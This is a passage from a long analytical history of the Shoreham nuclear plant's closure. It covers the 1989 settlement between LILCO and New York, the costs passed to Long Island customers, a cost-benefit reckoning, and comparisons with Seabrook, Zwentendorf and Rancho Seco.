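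Many of the people who had sued cared more about closing Shoreham than about the money. The judge called closure their overriding theme, and the expert thought the terms fair if the plant closed. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989) reported that the settlement did not guarantee closure and that the lawyers disagreed about whether it would lead to it. LILCO and the customers' lawyer signed the final version on 27 February, the day before the company's agreement with the governor. The two settlements supported each other, because LILCO needed to end the lawsuit to regain its credit rating and the customers' representatives wanted the reactor shut.

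In 1990 the Second Circuit confirmed that LILCO had been right to worry. It held that RICO does apply to public utilities, so Weinstein's reason for setting aside the verdict was wrong. The court rejected LILCO's legal objections but still upheld judgment for the company because the county's evidence was insufficient. Suffolk County, which had withdrawn from the customers' settlement to defend its verdict, received no damages, although the court allowed it to claim legal fees.

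### The agreement of 28 February 1989

The final agreement kept the $1 sale price. It also left LILCO independent, although the LIPA Act's supporters had hoped to replace the company. The table shows the exchange, including the rate arrangements that the PSC approved to carry it out.

| Matter | What LILCO gave or accepted | What LILCO received |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Shoreham, for $1, and a promise never to run it | A regulatory asset of $4.2 billion, to be recovered from customers |
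| Closing costs | Responsibility for paying LIPA's costs of owning and dismantling the plant | Permission to pass these costs on to customers |
| Rates | Limits on the size of future increases | An immediate rise of 5.4 per cent, then scheduled annual rises |
| Credit | PSC control over the pace of its recovery | A plan to return it to investment grade as an investor-owned company |
| Litigation | Suspension of its appeal against the LIPA Act | An end to certain cases between it and the state |
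| Future supply | Consultation with LIPA on a least-cost plan | Up to three new 300 MW units, which the state's power authority would build |

The state did not promise to leave LILCO alone, but LILCO kept some protection against a later takeover. It could revive its appeal against the LIPA Act if LIPA tried to acquire an interest in the company by any means.

In March 1989 LILCO and the PSC made a separate Rate Moderation Agreement, a ten-year plan for restoring the company's finances while limiting the rise in rates. The 5.4 per cent increase had already taken effect on 18 February. The PSC then allowed 5 per cent in December 1989 and again in December 1990, followed by 4.15, 4.1 and 4 per cent in the next three Decembers. Each increase applied to rates that the earlier ones had already raised, so together they came to:

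1.054 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.0415 × 1.041 × 1.04 = 1.31

The increases compounded to about 31 per cent between February 1989 and December 1993, although they add up to just under 28 per cent. The last three were slightly below the 4.5 to 5 per cent anticipated in the plan, and the PSC allowed no increase in December 1994. A single increase of 31 per cent would have brought in the money sooner, but it would have been much harder to defend in public.

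LILCO's shareholders approved the agreement in June 1989, as the New York State Comptroller reports. In April, LILCO's lawyers were still telling the NRC that nobody could predict the shareholders' vote. The Comptroller also dates the approvals by LILCO's board and LIPA's trustees to June, and the PSC's approval to April. The New York Appellate Division says that all the required approvals had been given by April, when LILCO and LIPA signed the papers transferring the plant. The court was probably relying on the date of those papers.

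### Whether the state forced LILCO out or paid it to leave

Besides withholding its help with evacuation, the state put pressure on LILCO by refusing it higher rates, threatening its recovery of construction costs and creating an authority with the power to take it over. Judge Weinstein found that Shoreham would have been operating by early 1989 if the county and the state had cooperated. He estimated that their change of policy had cost LILCO and others at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He awarded the company nothing for this, because the county had a constitutional right to oppose the plant.

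Many Long Islanders called the agreement a "sweetheart deal" because it rescued LILCO at its customers' expense and, in their view, did not hold managers and shareholders sufficiently responsible. Catacosinos later received a $42 million severance package, which New York's attorney general investigated while LIPA was taking over LILCO, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Analysis*. The payment came years after the settlement and is not evidence of why he agreed to it, but it helps explain why resentment of the company's managers lasted so long.

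The critics were right that LILCO had bargaining power. LIPA had failed three times to buy the company, and the PSC's own analysts had advised against a takeover. The state also had reasons to settle quickly. It had failed to block the licence at the NRC, and once the reactor was supplying electricity, closing it would be more expensive and harder to justify.

Much of what the state offered LILCO in 1989 was relief from the state's own threats. Under the PSC's 1985 ruling, LILCO could already expect to recover about as much as the settlement's $4.2 billion if the plant opened, and it would have had a working reactor as well. It had little reason to prefer the settlement unless it doubted that the state would let it run the plant and charge customers for it.

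Those threats made LILCO willing to give up a plant it was about to be allowed to run. It accepted this agreement after rejecting LIPA's bids because of the money. A purchase at $12 a share would have ended the company's independence, whereas the settlement preserved it and gave LILCO a way to repay its lenders. LILCO probably would not have surrendered the plant if the state had offered only the $1.

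The state could make this offer because the PSC's control of rates allowed it both to punish LILCO and to compensate the company. The commission refused a rate increase in 1987, then granted six between 1989 and 1993. LILCO's customers would pay the $4.2 billion over several decades, so Cuomo did not have to find it in the state budget. They had no vote on the agreement, although many had wanted the plant closed.

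### The attempts to save the plant

Opponents challenged the settlement in the state courts soon after the NRC issued the full-power licence in April 1989. One challenger, Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, had earlier sued Suffolk County for refusing to plan for an emergency. J. Kenneth Dollard and others sued LIPA, and a contractors' association from Nassau and Suffolk counties led a case against the PSC. The United States government joined Dollard's side, according to the New York Court of Appeals.

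The challengers relied mainly on the wording of the LIPA Act, which required LIPA to close Shoreham after acquiring enough of LILCO's shares or all of its property. They argued that LIPA therefore had to take over the company before it could close the plant. They also objected that the settlement strengthened LILCO, which the legislature had wanted to replace, and that the governor had in effect made a new law.

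The New York Appellate Division rejected these arguments in 1990. The Act let LIPA choose whether to acquire "all or any part" of LILCO's assets. The judges found it inconceivable that legislators, who had known that a full takeover might never happen, had meant Shoreham's closure to depend on one. The bill's chief sponsor in the Assembly had told his colleagues that, whatever kind of plant Shoreham was, "the point is it will not open". LIPA had also obtained a study showing that LILCO's rates would be lower under the settlement than with the plant running.

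On 22 October 1991 the New York Court of Appeals upheld the settlement. Judge Hancock dissented, arguing that the Act allowed LIPA to acquire LILCO's property only if LIPA replaced the company as Long Island's utility and could supply power at lower rates. He argued that the governor had defeated the law's purpose by closing the plant while leaving LILCO in business. His objection is serious because the legislature had called public ownership the best solution. But the majority's reading better fits the broad discretion the Act granted, and it achieved the goal the bill's supporters had stressed most.

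Federal officials who wanted to keep Shoreham had a practical problem as well as a legal one. If the challengers had won, the plant would still have belonged to a company that no longer wanted to run it and needed the PSC's permission to charge customers for it.

The federal government was also divided. While the United States was opposing LIPA in the state courts, the NRC was considering a joint request from LILCO and LIPA, made in June 1990, to transfer Shoreham's operating licence. In February 1992, four months after the Court of Appeals ruled, the commission approved the transfer to LIPA, which New York law barred from running any nuclear plant.

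## Whether closing a finished plant was worth the cost

After the NRC transferred the licence in 1992, LIPA had to dismantle the reactor while LILCO's customers were still paying off the debt from the plant. Most Long Islanders had wanted it closed, but many resented the continued payments. Customers would have paid for most of the plant's construction even if it had run, so the size of their bills does not show whether closing it was a mistake.

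### Who paid

Shareholders bore the PSC's $1.4 billion disallowance and, by LILCO's estimate, lost about $1 billion in dividends. Adding the two amounts overstates their loss, because the cash LILCO withheld stayed in a company they owned. The $780 million tax deduction also saved them about $265 million at the 34 per cent federal corporate rate. Their net loss was therefore between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion.

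Customers paid much more. They had to repay the $4.2 billion regulatory asset over 40 years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. The New York State Comptroller put that balance at $3.5 billion at the end of 1994. A 10 per cent return on it, for example, would have cost customers $350 million a year before they repaid any of the asset.

They also had to cover about $965 million in closure, tax and property costs. The Comptroller's study is inconsistent about whether this includes the $181.5 million for decommissioning, but its summary suggests that it does. The largest item, $418 million, was for local taxes and payments in place of taxes on a plant that earned nothing. By April 1995 LIPA had sold about $873,000 worth of the plant's equipment.

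Dismantling the reactor went far better than building it. LIPA kept to its budget of $186 million and its schedule of 27 months. Finding a use for the building was harder. A consultant thought LIPA could convert it into a 413 MW gas-fired plant for a little over $215 million, but LIPA put the plan off because Long Island did not yet need the capacity. The New York and Connecticut transport departments proposed a terminal for ferries to New Haven, but Suffolk County's budget office rejected the idea because it would take more than eight years to make a profit.

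LILCO calculated how much of its customers' annual bills went on Shoreham.

| Year | Share of average bill | Average household | Average business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 25% | $316 | $2,766 |
| 1994 | 32% | $424 | $3,735 |
| 1995 (projected) | 27% | $357 | $3,151 |

In the summer of 1994 LILCO charged an average of 18.0 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest rate in the country, against a national average of 9.3 cents. If Shoreham made up 32 per cent of LILCO's rate, it accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, and LILCO's other costs came to about 12.2 cents, still almost a third above the national average. Other utilities in the region were also expensive. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, charged 15.9 cents.

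### What became of the debt

After another failed offer in June 1995, LIPA took over LILCO on 28 May 1998. It kept the local grid and LILCO's 18 per cent share of the Nine Mile Point 2 reactor in upstate New York, according to LIPA's *Annual Disclosure Report* (2026). LILCO's gas business and its oil- and gas-fired power stations went to KeySpan, which National Grid later bought.

Newsday reports that the takeover left LIPA with just over $8 billion of debt, including $3.2 billion to refinance old LILCO debt, most of it tied to Shoreham. LILCO's shareholders received $2.4 billion. Public ownership lowered the interest cost of the debt, because investors pay no federal tax on the interest from LIPA's bonds and so accept a lower rate. Federal taxpayers therefore funded some of Long Island's saving.

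The newspaper also cites a State Assembly projection that LIPA would pay $23.4 billion on the debt in the first decade, including $14.3 billion in interest. The projection probably covered the whole life of the bonds, because the other $9.1 billion would be principal, and LIPA did not repay the entire $8 billion within ten years.

Nobody can say exactly how much of LIPA's debt comes from Shoreham, because LIPA has refinanced much of its old debt and borrowed more to improve the grid. LIPA's *Basic Financial Statements and Required Supplementary Information* (2026) reports long-term debt of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also lists an "acquisition adjustment", the amount by which LIPA's purchase price exceeded the value of the net assets it received from LILCO. The closed reactor added almost nothing to those assets, so much of the excess is probably due to Shoreham. At the end of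 2025, LIPA had $98 million of the adjustment left to write off and planned to finish in October 2026. The adjustment is an accounting entry and doesn't measure what LIPA owes bondholders, although Newsday described the write-off as paying off the last of the LILCO debt.

Electricity customers in Suffolk County still pay a charge named after Shoreham. LILCO had complained for years that local governments overvalued the plant for property tax. A court awarded it $78 million for 1976 to 1983, and it was seeking hundreds of millions more for later years. In January 2000 LIPA settled the dispute by borrowing money to give customers $458 million in rebates and credits. Since June 2003 it has recovered the cost through the Suffolk charge, so the county's residents are in effect refunding the tax that their local governments and schools collected.

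LIPA set this surcharge at 2.2248 per cent of a Suffolk customer's bill (LIPA, 2025), up from 2.0121 per cent three years earlier (LIPA, 2022). Customers in Nassau County and the Rockaways, in Queens, do not pay it. The surcharge adds about $4 a month to a bill of $193.98, the average household bill in 2025 according to Newsday's *Long Islanders will pay an average of more than $7 per month*. LIPA still had $197 million to collect at the end of 2025 and expected to recover about $54 million of it in 2026. At that pace, Suffolk customers will be paying for Shoreham until late 2029.

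Long Island's electricity also remained expensive, though by 2013 Shoreham was only one of several reasons. A state audit found that households there paid 78 per cent more than the national median that year, according to Shelter Island Reporter's *State Comptroller unloads on LIPA* (2015).

### The case that closing it was a waste

The strongest argument against closing Shoreham is that its construction cost was already sunk in 1989. If the reactor had opened, Long Island customers would have paid roughly the same $4.2 billion for its construction, but they would have received electricity in return.

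Most of the $424 that an average household paid for Shoreham in 1994 was therefore not a cost of closing the plant, and some of the $965 million in later costs wasn't either. The $418 million in taxes moved money from electricity customers to local governments and schools, and the owner of a working plant would have paid taxes too. Any working reactor must eventually be decommissioned, so closing early mainly brought that expense forward. The real loss was the difference between what Shoreham would have cost to run and what Long Island paid to get the same power elsewhere.

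The replacement power came largely from burning oil and gas. An 820 MW reactor running at an average of 70 per cent of capacity produces about 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. If other plants emitted 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a rate between those of gas-fired and oil-fired steam plants, replacing Shoreham added about three million tonnes a year. Few people in the dispute talked about carbon dioxide in 1989, but the emissions would have done real harm even if no customer paid for them.

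Shoreham might also have lasted a long time. Nine Mile Point 2, built in the same period, is licensed until 2046. LIPA still buys power from its share of that reactor, while its main supply contract covers about 3,388 MW of oil- and gas-fired plants on Long Island.

### The case for closing it

Opponents answer that an accident at a working reactor could have done harm that far outweighed the fuel savings. It might have contaminated a populous island that, as the county argued, people could not leave quickly. Better evacuation would have reduced the number of people exposed to radiation but would not have protected their homes or land.

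Running the plant would also have required more spending. As reactors age, they need new equipment and become harder to decommission. LIPA dismantled a reactor that had barely run, but forty years of operation would have made many more components radioactive and produced spent fuel, for which the United States still has no permanent disposal site.

The fuel savings were uncertain too. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and stayed fairly low for most of the 1990s. LILCO also had enough generating capacity for several years, so Shoreham would mainly have saved fuel at existing stations, not the cost of building new ones. LIPA was not neutral, but its study's prediction that rates would be lower with the plant closed is plausible for a period of cheap oil.

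LILCO's plans for reactors at Lloyd Harbor and New Haven had already failed before the 1989 decision to close Shoreham. That makes the money saved on other reactors Long Island never built a weak defence of the decision, though some opponents of the plant would count it. Closing Shoreham may have discouraged later proposals, but whether that was a benefit depends on what those reactors would have cost and how much one values low-carbon power.

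### Which assumptions decide the answer

Suppose Shoreham had produced 5 million MWh a year and its staff, fuel, repairs and new equipment had cost $150 million a year. LILCO estimated in 1984 that the plant would save $240 million a year in oil, or $48 per MWh at that output. Running the plant would then have saved $90 million a year overall. If oil had cost half as much, the plant would have lost $30 million a year.

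The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The last column gives the value in 1989 of 30 years of such gains or losses, discounted at 7 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Gain or loss per year from running | Value over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel at its 1984 price | +$90 million | +$1.1 billion |
| Fuel at half its 1984 price | −$30 million | −$0.4 billion |
| Fuel at half price; each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided is worth $20 | +$30 million | +$0.4 billion |
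| Fuel at its 1984 price; the reactor averages only 50% of its maximum output | +$20 million | +$0.3 billion |
| Fuel at its 1984 price; a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion | −$10 million | −$0.1 billion |

The running cost is an assumption. If it were $200 million a year, the gain at 1984 fuel prices would fall from $90 million to $40 million.

Running the plant would also have saved money by postponing the closure costs, though less than their full amount. LILCO reported closure costs of about $550 million, excluding taxes. If running Shoreham had postponed all of these costs for 30 years but tripled them to $1.65 billion, LILCO could have covered them by setting aside about $220 million in 1989 at 7 per cent interest. Postponing closure would therefore have been worth roughly $330 million, almost enough to offset the loss from running the plant with cheap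 fuel.

The accident risk is the hardest number to choose. By 1989 the world's power reactors had run for about 5,000 years combined, with one accident, Chernobyl, that spread radiation widely. A 1-in-5,000 annual chance of a $100 billion accident would add $20 million a year to the plant's expected cost. The risk at Shoreham was probably lower, because Chernobyl's reactor was a very different design and had no full containment building. A 1-in-100,000 chance would add only $1 million a year. People who distrusted both LILCO and the NRC had little reason to accept the lower figure, and anyone who thought the chance was nearer 1 in 1,000 should have wanted the plant closed.

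Closing Shoreham was probably a waste, but a much smaller one than the full $5.6 billion. With cheap fuel, running the plant and closing it were close to equal in purely financial terms. Fuel prices rose after 2000, which would have made the reactor more valuable, although discounting gives those later years less weight. Putting any substantial value on avoided carbon dioxide emissions makes running the plant the better choice.

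Even at 1984 fuel prices, the loss from closing the plant was about $90 million a year, or about $90 for each of LILCO's roughly one million customers. Three-quarters of Long Islanders opposed the plant in 1986, and some would have thought $90 a year a fair price for not living near it. But nobody let them decide that separately from the much larger bill for building the plant.

### Shoreham and New York's nuclear plans in 2026

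In October 2026 New York State bought nearly 750 acres around the plant from National Grid for $28.25 million. It was the state environmental department's largest land purchase on Long Island, according to Tullis's *NYS preserves 750 acres around Shoreham nuclear power plant for state forest* (2026). The land, which includes beaches, 100-foot bluffs and woods, will become a state forest. New York Almanack's *NYS Acquires Former Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant Lands* (2026) says the state plans to add parking, trails and better beach access.

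The forest benefits the public, but that benefit may not be a result of closing the reactor, since the owner of a working plant might also have kept the surrounding land empty. The purchase did not include the plant itself. LIPA owns the building and about 57 acres, and told Newsday it had no plans for the central plant.

Long Island's electricity supply is a concern again. The state's grid manager had warned that the island could be 254 MW short by 2030. *LIPA addresses power deficiency with retrofits and contracts* (Harrington, 2026) reports that LIPA avoided this shortfall by adding emissions controls to three small plants in Shoreham and Glenwood Landing and by securing capacity on two undersea cables. The island could still be more than 500 MW short by the mid-2030s.

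Cables from neighbouring regions supply around 40 per cent of LIPA's power, according to Newsday, and those regions have less to spare than they used to. The large plants on the island are more than 50 years old, and a speaker quoted by Newsday warned that one unit at Island Park would be 90 in 2045. National Grid, which owns the plants, wants to rebuild them and says the work is urgent. It would profit from the contracts, but Harrington also quotes a former chairman of the PSC who thinks the measures are probably necessary and will be expensive. A decade ago LIPA estimated that rebuilding would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion for each large plant.

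An 820 MW reactor would be useful in these conditions, but its loss is not the whole cause of the shortage. If Shoreham had opened, LIPA would probably have bought less capacity elsewhere over the past 30 years. The island would now have a different mix of plants and cables, including one large reactor almost 40 years old.

New York's government supports new nuclear power again. In 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul set a goal of one gigawatt of new nuclear capacity, according to South Shore Press' *Gov. Hochul and the $33 Billion Nuclear Bailout*. In January 2026 she raised it to five gigawatts, about six times Shoreham's capacity. Her Republican opponent in that year's election, Bruce Blakeman, also supported nuclear power, although he was the executive of Nassau County, where some of the customers who had paid for Shoreham lived.

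Public opposition to nuclear plants has softened but not disappeared. *Resistance to nuclear plants softens in NYS* (Clukey, 2026) cites Siena polls in which opposition to new plants in New York fell from 47 per cent in April 2025 to 41 per cent in March 2026. Support stayed at 35 per cent, so the fall in opposition brought no net gain in support. In a national Gallup poll, 53 per cent of respondents opposed a nuclear plant in their own area. Half of adults under 35 favoured one nearby, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 55 and over, who are more likely to remember Three Mile Island.

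Opponents now cite Shoreham mainly as a warning about money. In the 2026 state legislative session, Senator Kevin Parker led an effort to pass a moratorium on new nuclear plants. His bill pointed to Shoreham's lasting cost to customers and put the price of Hochul's five-gigawatt programme at $100 billion, according to Shelter Island Reporter's *Hochul advances nuclear development*. An opinion essay in Newsday uses the same figure and argues that the programme would raise rates on Long Island even if the reactors were built elsewhere.

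The $100 billion estimate comes to $20,000 per kilowatt. Shoreham cost about $6,800 per kilowatt, and American consumer prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so the opponents are in effect assuming that every new reactor will cost as much per kilowatt as Shoreham did, after inflation. That is a pessimistic assumption, but New York can still act on it, because Hochul's reactors have not been built and the state can still avoid their construction cost. The bill stalled before the session ended, and legislators can take it up again in January 2027.

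## Why Shoreham closed when other disputed reactors opened

Protest, the refusal to plan an evacuation, lack of money, the threat of a takeover and a payment to LILCO all came before the plant closed, so Shoreham's history alone cannot show which mattered most. Other reactors faced only some of these pressures. The closest comparison is Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast near the Massachusetts border. It began regular full-power operation in August 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Operating at Full-Power* (1990), about 14 months after LILCO's shareholders voted to give up Shoreham.

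### The same refusal at Seabrook

The Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Licensed After 20 Yrs* (1990) traces the Seabrook project to 1968, when planners expected two reactors to cost $1 billion. The cost reached $6.4 billion even though the owners stopped work on the second reactor. Northeast Utilities, which later took over the lead owner, says the first reactor was finished in 1986. The reactor then stood idle for about four years, roughly as long as Shoreham waited for its licence.

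Protest at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was at least as fierce as at Shoreham. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people there, over twice as many as at Shoreham's largest demonstration two years later. But John Sununu, the state's governor for most of the 1980s, strongly supported the plant.

Opponents also had a good argument about evacuation. As many as 70,000 people crowded the nearby beaches in summer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*. Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis's staff concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible, and he refused to submit a plan for the six Massachusetts municipalities within 10 miles of the reactor. The owners wrote one themselves, as LILCO had done.

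The NRC applied its realism doctrine to both Shoreham and Seabrook. Massachusetts, New York and Suffolk County jointly challenged the doctrine in the First Circuit and lost in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). LILCO and Seabrook's lead owner both sided with the NRC in that case.

Massachusetts then tried to show how much radiation people on the beaches would receive in particular accidents. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), the NRC refused to hear the state's four experts because it judged emergency plans against 16 general standards, not by predicting the effects of specific accidents. In November 1989 one of the NRC's appeal panels found that four matters needed more work, including how to shelter people on the beaches. Two days later a licensing board authorized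 the full-power licence anyway. The commission let it take effect in March 1990, and the court upheld the licence.

New Hampshire wrote an emergency plan for its side of the border, even though the town of Hampton opposed the reactor in court. LILCO's task was harder because it had no help from its state or county. But the NRC licensed both plants within a year of each other, so the refusal to plan cannot explain why only one opened.

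### A bankrupt owner and a willing state

Seabrook had worse financial trouble than Shoreham. Its lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, which LILCO never did. Bankruptcy can wipe out shareholders and force lenders to accept less than they are owed, but the reactor still stands, and the cost of building it is already sunk.

New Hampshire and New York both rescued a weakened utility by raising its customers' rates, but only New Hampshire's customers got a working reactor. Northeast Utilities, which already operated four nuclear units, agreed to take over PSNH. New Hampshire's regulators approved the $2.3 billion plan, which projected seven annual rate increases of 5.5 per cent, the Bangor Daily News reported. Together, those increases would raise rates by about 45 per cent. LILCO's customers paid increases of about 31 per cent between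 1989 and 1993 after New York's settlement.

The *Initial Decision* (1990) by a judge at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which must approve such mergers, shows that the rescue strongly favoured opening the plant. Northeast Utilities expected to cut Seabrook's operating costs by $527 million, and New Hampshire's regulators called Northeast's management of the reactor a substantial reason to accept the merger. PSNH's investors had gone six years without dividends, and much of what they stood to recover depended on the merger. The state's governor, attorney general, regulators and legislature all accepted the plan.

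New Hampshire law barred PSNH from charging customers for a plant still under construction, which left the company short of money for years. But the law did not prevent it from charging for Seabrook's operating costs once the reactor was supplying the public. According to the D.C. Circuit, the NRC gave this as a reason for refusing to examine the bankrupt company's finances before granting the full-power licence.

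LILCO faced a similar loss under New York's Used and Useful Act if Shoreham did not open. The difference was that New York was also trying to keep Shoreham shut. A company that cannot recover its money until its plant runs will try hard to open the plant if the state allows it, but has good reason to look for another way to recover the money if the state does not.

Massachusetts is the most useful comparison with New York. Like Cuomo, Governor Dukakis refused to take part in emergency planning, and he also fought the licence before the NRC and in court. But he did not appoint the commission that set PSNH's rates, and he could not offer the company money to close its reactor. New Hampshire had those powers and used them to help the reactor open.

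The takeovers also had opposite purposes. Northeast Utilities wanted to run Seabrook, but the law that created LIPA required it to close Shoreham.

Ownership may have helped Seabrook as well. A consortium owned it, so a state that wanted it closed would have needed to reach agreement with several companies, some of them outside New Hampshire. Cuomo had to deal only with LILCO, which probably made the Long Island settlement easier. But New Hampshire never tried to close Seabrook, so its history does not show how much difference a single owner makes.

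### Two plants that voters stopped

Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in the 1970s. Its owner, a joint venture, advertised nuclear power as protection against pressure from oil suppliers, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on a law that would have allowed the plant to start. Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* reports that 50.5 per cent voted against it on a turnout of 64 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

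The company kept its idle plant for more than six years. According to *After the referendum*, a history of the plant, the shareholders did not agree to liquidate it until March 1985, and the total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. A ban can therefore stop a reactor even if its owner has not given up on the project. Because the plant had never run, the company could sell its fuel rods, whereas LILCO's customers had to pay to dispose of Shoreham's.

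Austria's parliament could ban the plant because no higher government could overrule it. Federal pre-emption limited New York's power, so the state needed either LILCO's consent or ownership of Shoreham, which is why money was so important there.

Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, California, had been running since 1974. It belonged to the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public utility with an elected board. In December 1985 a fault cooled the reactor dangerously fast. The district kept the plant shut for 27 months and spent more than $440 million on repairs and replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Reject Rancho Seco Nuclear Plant* (1989). Customers' rates rose 90 per cent between 1985 and 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rancho Seco A-Plant Facing a Live-or-Die Decision From Voters*.

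In June 1988 voters chose, by 51.6 to 48.4 per cent, to give Rancho Seco another chance. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989) reported that the district would have to close the plant permanently if the reactor ran below half its capacity for four months in a row. Setting such a rule in advance is a sensible guard against escalation, but this one was lenient. The plant could have produced nothing for three months, run at 51 per cent for the fourth, and repeated that pattern forever without breaking the rule, averaging about 13 per cent of capacity.

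The reactor passed this test but disappointed voters. Supporters had promised that it would run at 70 per cent of capacity. The Los Angeles Times reported 44 per cent for the trial year in one article and 38 per cent in a later one. The 44 per cent figure is more likely, because the earlier article gives 38 per cent as the plant's lifetime average. Supporters argued that Sacramento should not give up on such a large investment. By the end of May they had raised more than $300,000, mostly from the nuclear industry, while their opponents had raised over $170,000.

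On 6 June 1989 voters rejected the plant by 53.4 to 46.6 per cent. The vote was probably advisory, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacramento Voters Shut Down Nuclear Plant* and a newsletter of the electrical workers' union, IBEW Local 1245 (1989), both report, although the Los Angeles Times says it was binding. According to the Monitor, most directors had promised to respect the result. The directors began closing the plant the next day. In September they turned down a $250 million proposal from a group of companies to buy and run it, according to another edition of the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989).

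Sacramento's voters were also the utility's customers and, in effect, its owners. They would have to pay the cost of closing Rancho Seco, which the general manager put at $210 million, but they had no shareholders to compensate. American opponents of nuclear power had lost all 14 earlier ballot measures, which the Los Angeles Times says were advisory votes on privately owned plants. Rancho Seco's poor record also helped its opponents, so public ownership alone may not have been enough to close it.

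### Which explanations survive

| | Shoreham | Seabrook | Zwentendorf | Rancho Seco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | Finished, tested at low power | Finished in 1986 | Finished, never run | Running since 1974 |
| **Owner** | One private utility | Consortium led by PSNH | Joint-venture company | Public utility with an elected board |
| **Public opposition** | 74% in a 1986 poll | Mass protests | 50.5% of voters | 53.4% of voters |
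| **Refusal to plan an evacuation** | County and state | Massachusetts, but not New Hampshire | Not the obstacle | Not the obstacle |
| **Financial trouble** | Owner close to bankruptcy | Lead owner bankrupt | Losses followed the vote | Costly repairs and steep rate rises |
| **Takeover** | State threatened one in order to close the plant | Another utility wanted to run the plant | None | Board refused a buyer |
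| **Those with most power over the owner** | Wanted closure | Wanted the plant open | Voted against the plant | Voted for closure |
| **Offer to the owner** | $4.2 billion from customers if the plant closed | Higher rates, with the plant running | None on the ballot | None |
| **Outcome** | Closed in 1989 | Opened in 1990 | Never opened | Closed in 1989 |

Seabrook opened despite protest, a refusal to plan for an evacuation and financial collapse, so those three are not enough to close a reactor. Voters rejected Zwentendorf and Rancho Seco without a dispute over evacuation, a threatened takeover or a payment to a private owner, so a reactor can be stopped without any of these. But Austria's parliament could ban Zwentendorf and Sacramento's directors could close Rancho Seco because their utility owned it, whereas New York had to persuade a private company to give up Shoreham.

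All three plants that closed had lost the support of the people with the most power over their owners, and those people did not license reactors. In the two American closures, they controlled the owner's income or elected its board. The NRC, which licensed American reactors, was willing to let Shoreham run and had allowed Rancho Seco to restart.

Four plants are too few to prove a general rule. They are also well-known cases, and many reactors opened or closed with much less argument. The comparison is more useful for showing that a pressure was not enough to stop a plant than for measuring how much it contributed.

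### What research on ending projects adds

Plant managers did not make the final decision on their own initiative in any of the three closures. At Rancho Seco, the general manager, Richard Byrne, warned that keeping the plant could bankrupt the utility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Board Moves to Let Voters Decide Fate of Rancho Seco Plant*. He had supported Seabrook in his previous job, so he was not an opponent of nuclear power. But closing the reactor took two public votes.

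Research on companies also suggests that an exit often begins with a change of leader. Chulkov and Barron (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures*, studied more than 3,000 American companies between 1992 and 2018. They separated planned successions from unplanned departures, in which a chief executive resigned, retired early or was fired. Companies were more likely to report newly discontinued operations just after an unplanned departure. Their return on assets for that year was also about 4 percentage points lower, relative to their industry, than it would otherwise have been. Planned successions had no significant effect on either measure.

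Chulkov and Barron argue that some executives hide a failing investment by continuing it, then leave before anyone finds out, and that their successors discover the problem and stop it. This explanation fits the results, but the data do not include what the executives knew. Another possible explanation is that a board that wants to close a division fires its chief executive first.

If a new leader's lack of responsibility for old decisions were enough to end failing projects, the 127 departures caused by illness or death should also have led to closures. Chulkov and Barron found no significant effect, although they could have missed a modest one in a group this small. LILCO's change of chairman in 1984 also suggests that new leadership is not enough.

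Staw and Ross advised companies to replace the managers who began a failing project or, failing that, to reassure them that the original decision had been reasonable. They expected managers to find it easier to stop if they felt less threatened. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested this advice on 123 experienced employees of an international engineering company. The participants imagined that their division had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a sale, but now seemed likely to lose the customer. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering everything.

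The researchers told half the participants to assume that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half that a predecessor had. Some in each group read that the decision had shown good judgement, and the others that it had shown poor judgement. Among those responsible for the decision, 21 of the 31 who were reassured chose to continue, compared with 9 of the 29 who were criticised. Staw and Ross had expected reassurance to make these participants less likely to continue. Reassurance made no significant difference to people who had inherited the project.

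In a second question, participants gave the lowest chance of a sale at which they would continue. Stopping meant a certain loss of $60,000, while continuing would lose $100,000 unless the sale came through, so continuing made sense only if the chance of a sale was above 40 per cent. Participants who had inherited the project required almost exactly that chance on average. Those responsible for it required 29 per cent after reassurance, which made them too willing to continue, and 49 per cent after criticism, which made them a little too cautious.

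Dunegan and colleagues varied how they described the options along with the reassurance, so the wording may have caused some of the difference. Participants who received reassurance read about saving and regaining money, while the others read about losing it. The experiment isn't evidence against paying an owner to leave, because it tested reassurance about a past decision, whereas New York's settlement changed what LILCO would gain by stopping.

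Much of the remaining research concerns software. Keil and Robey interviewed 42 auditors about how organizations turn around or abandon troubled computing projects. Their findings suggest that clear bad news is one trigger for doing so, and they recommend that the people who approve a project not be the ones who decide whether to continue it. Auditors are well placed to see such projects from outside, but they may overestimate how much their own warnings achieve.

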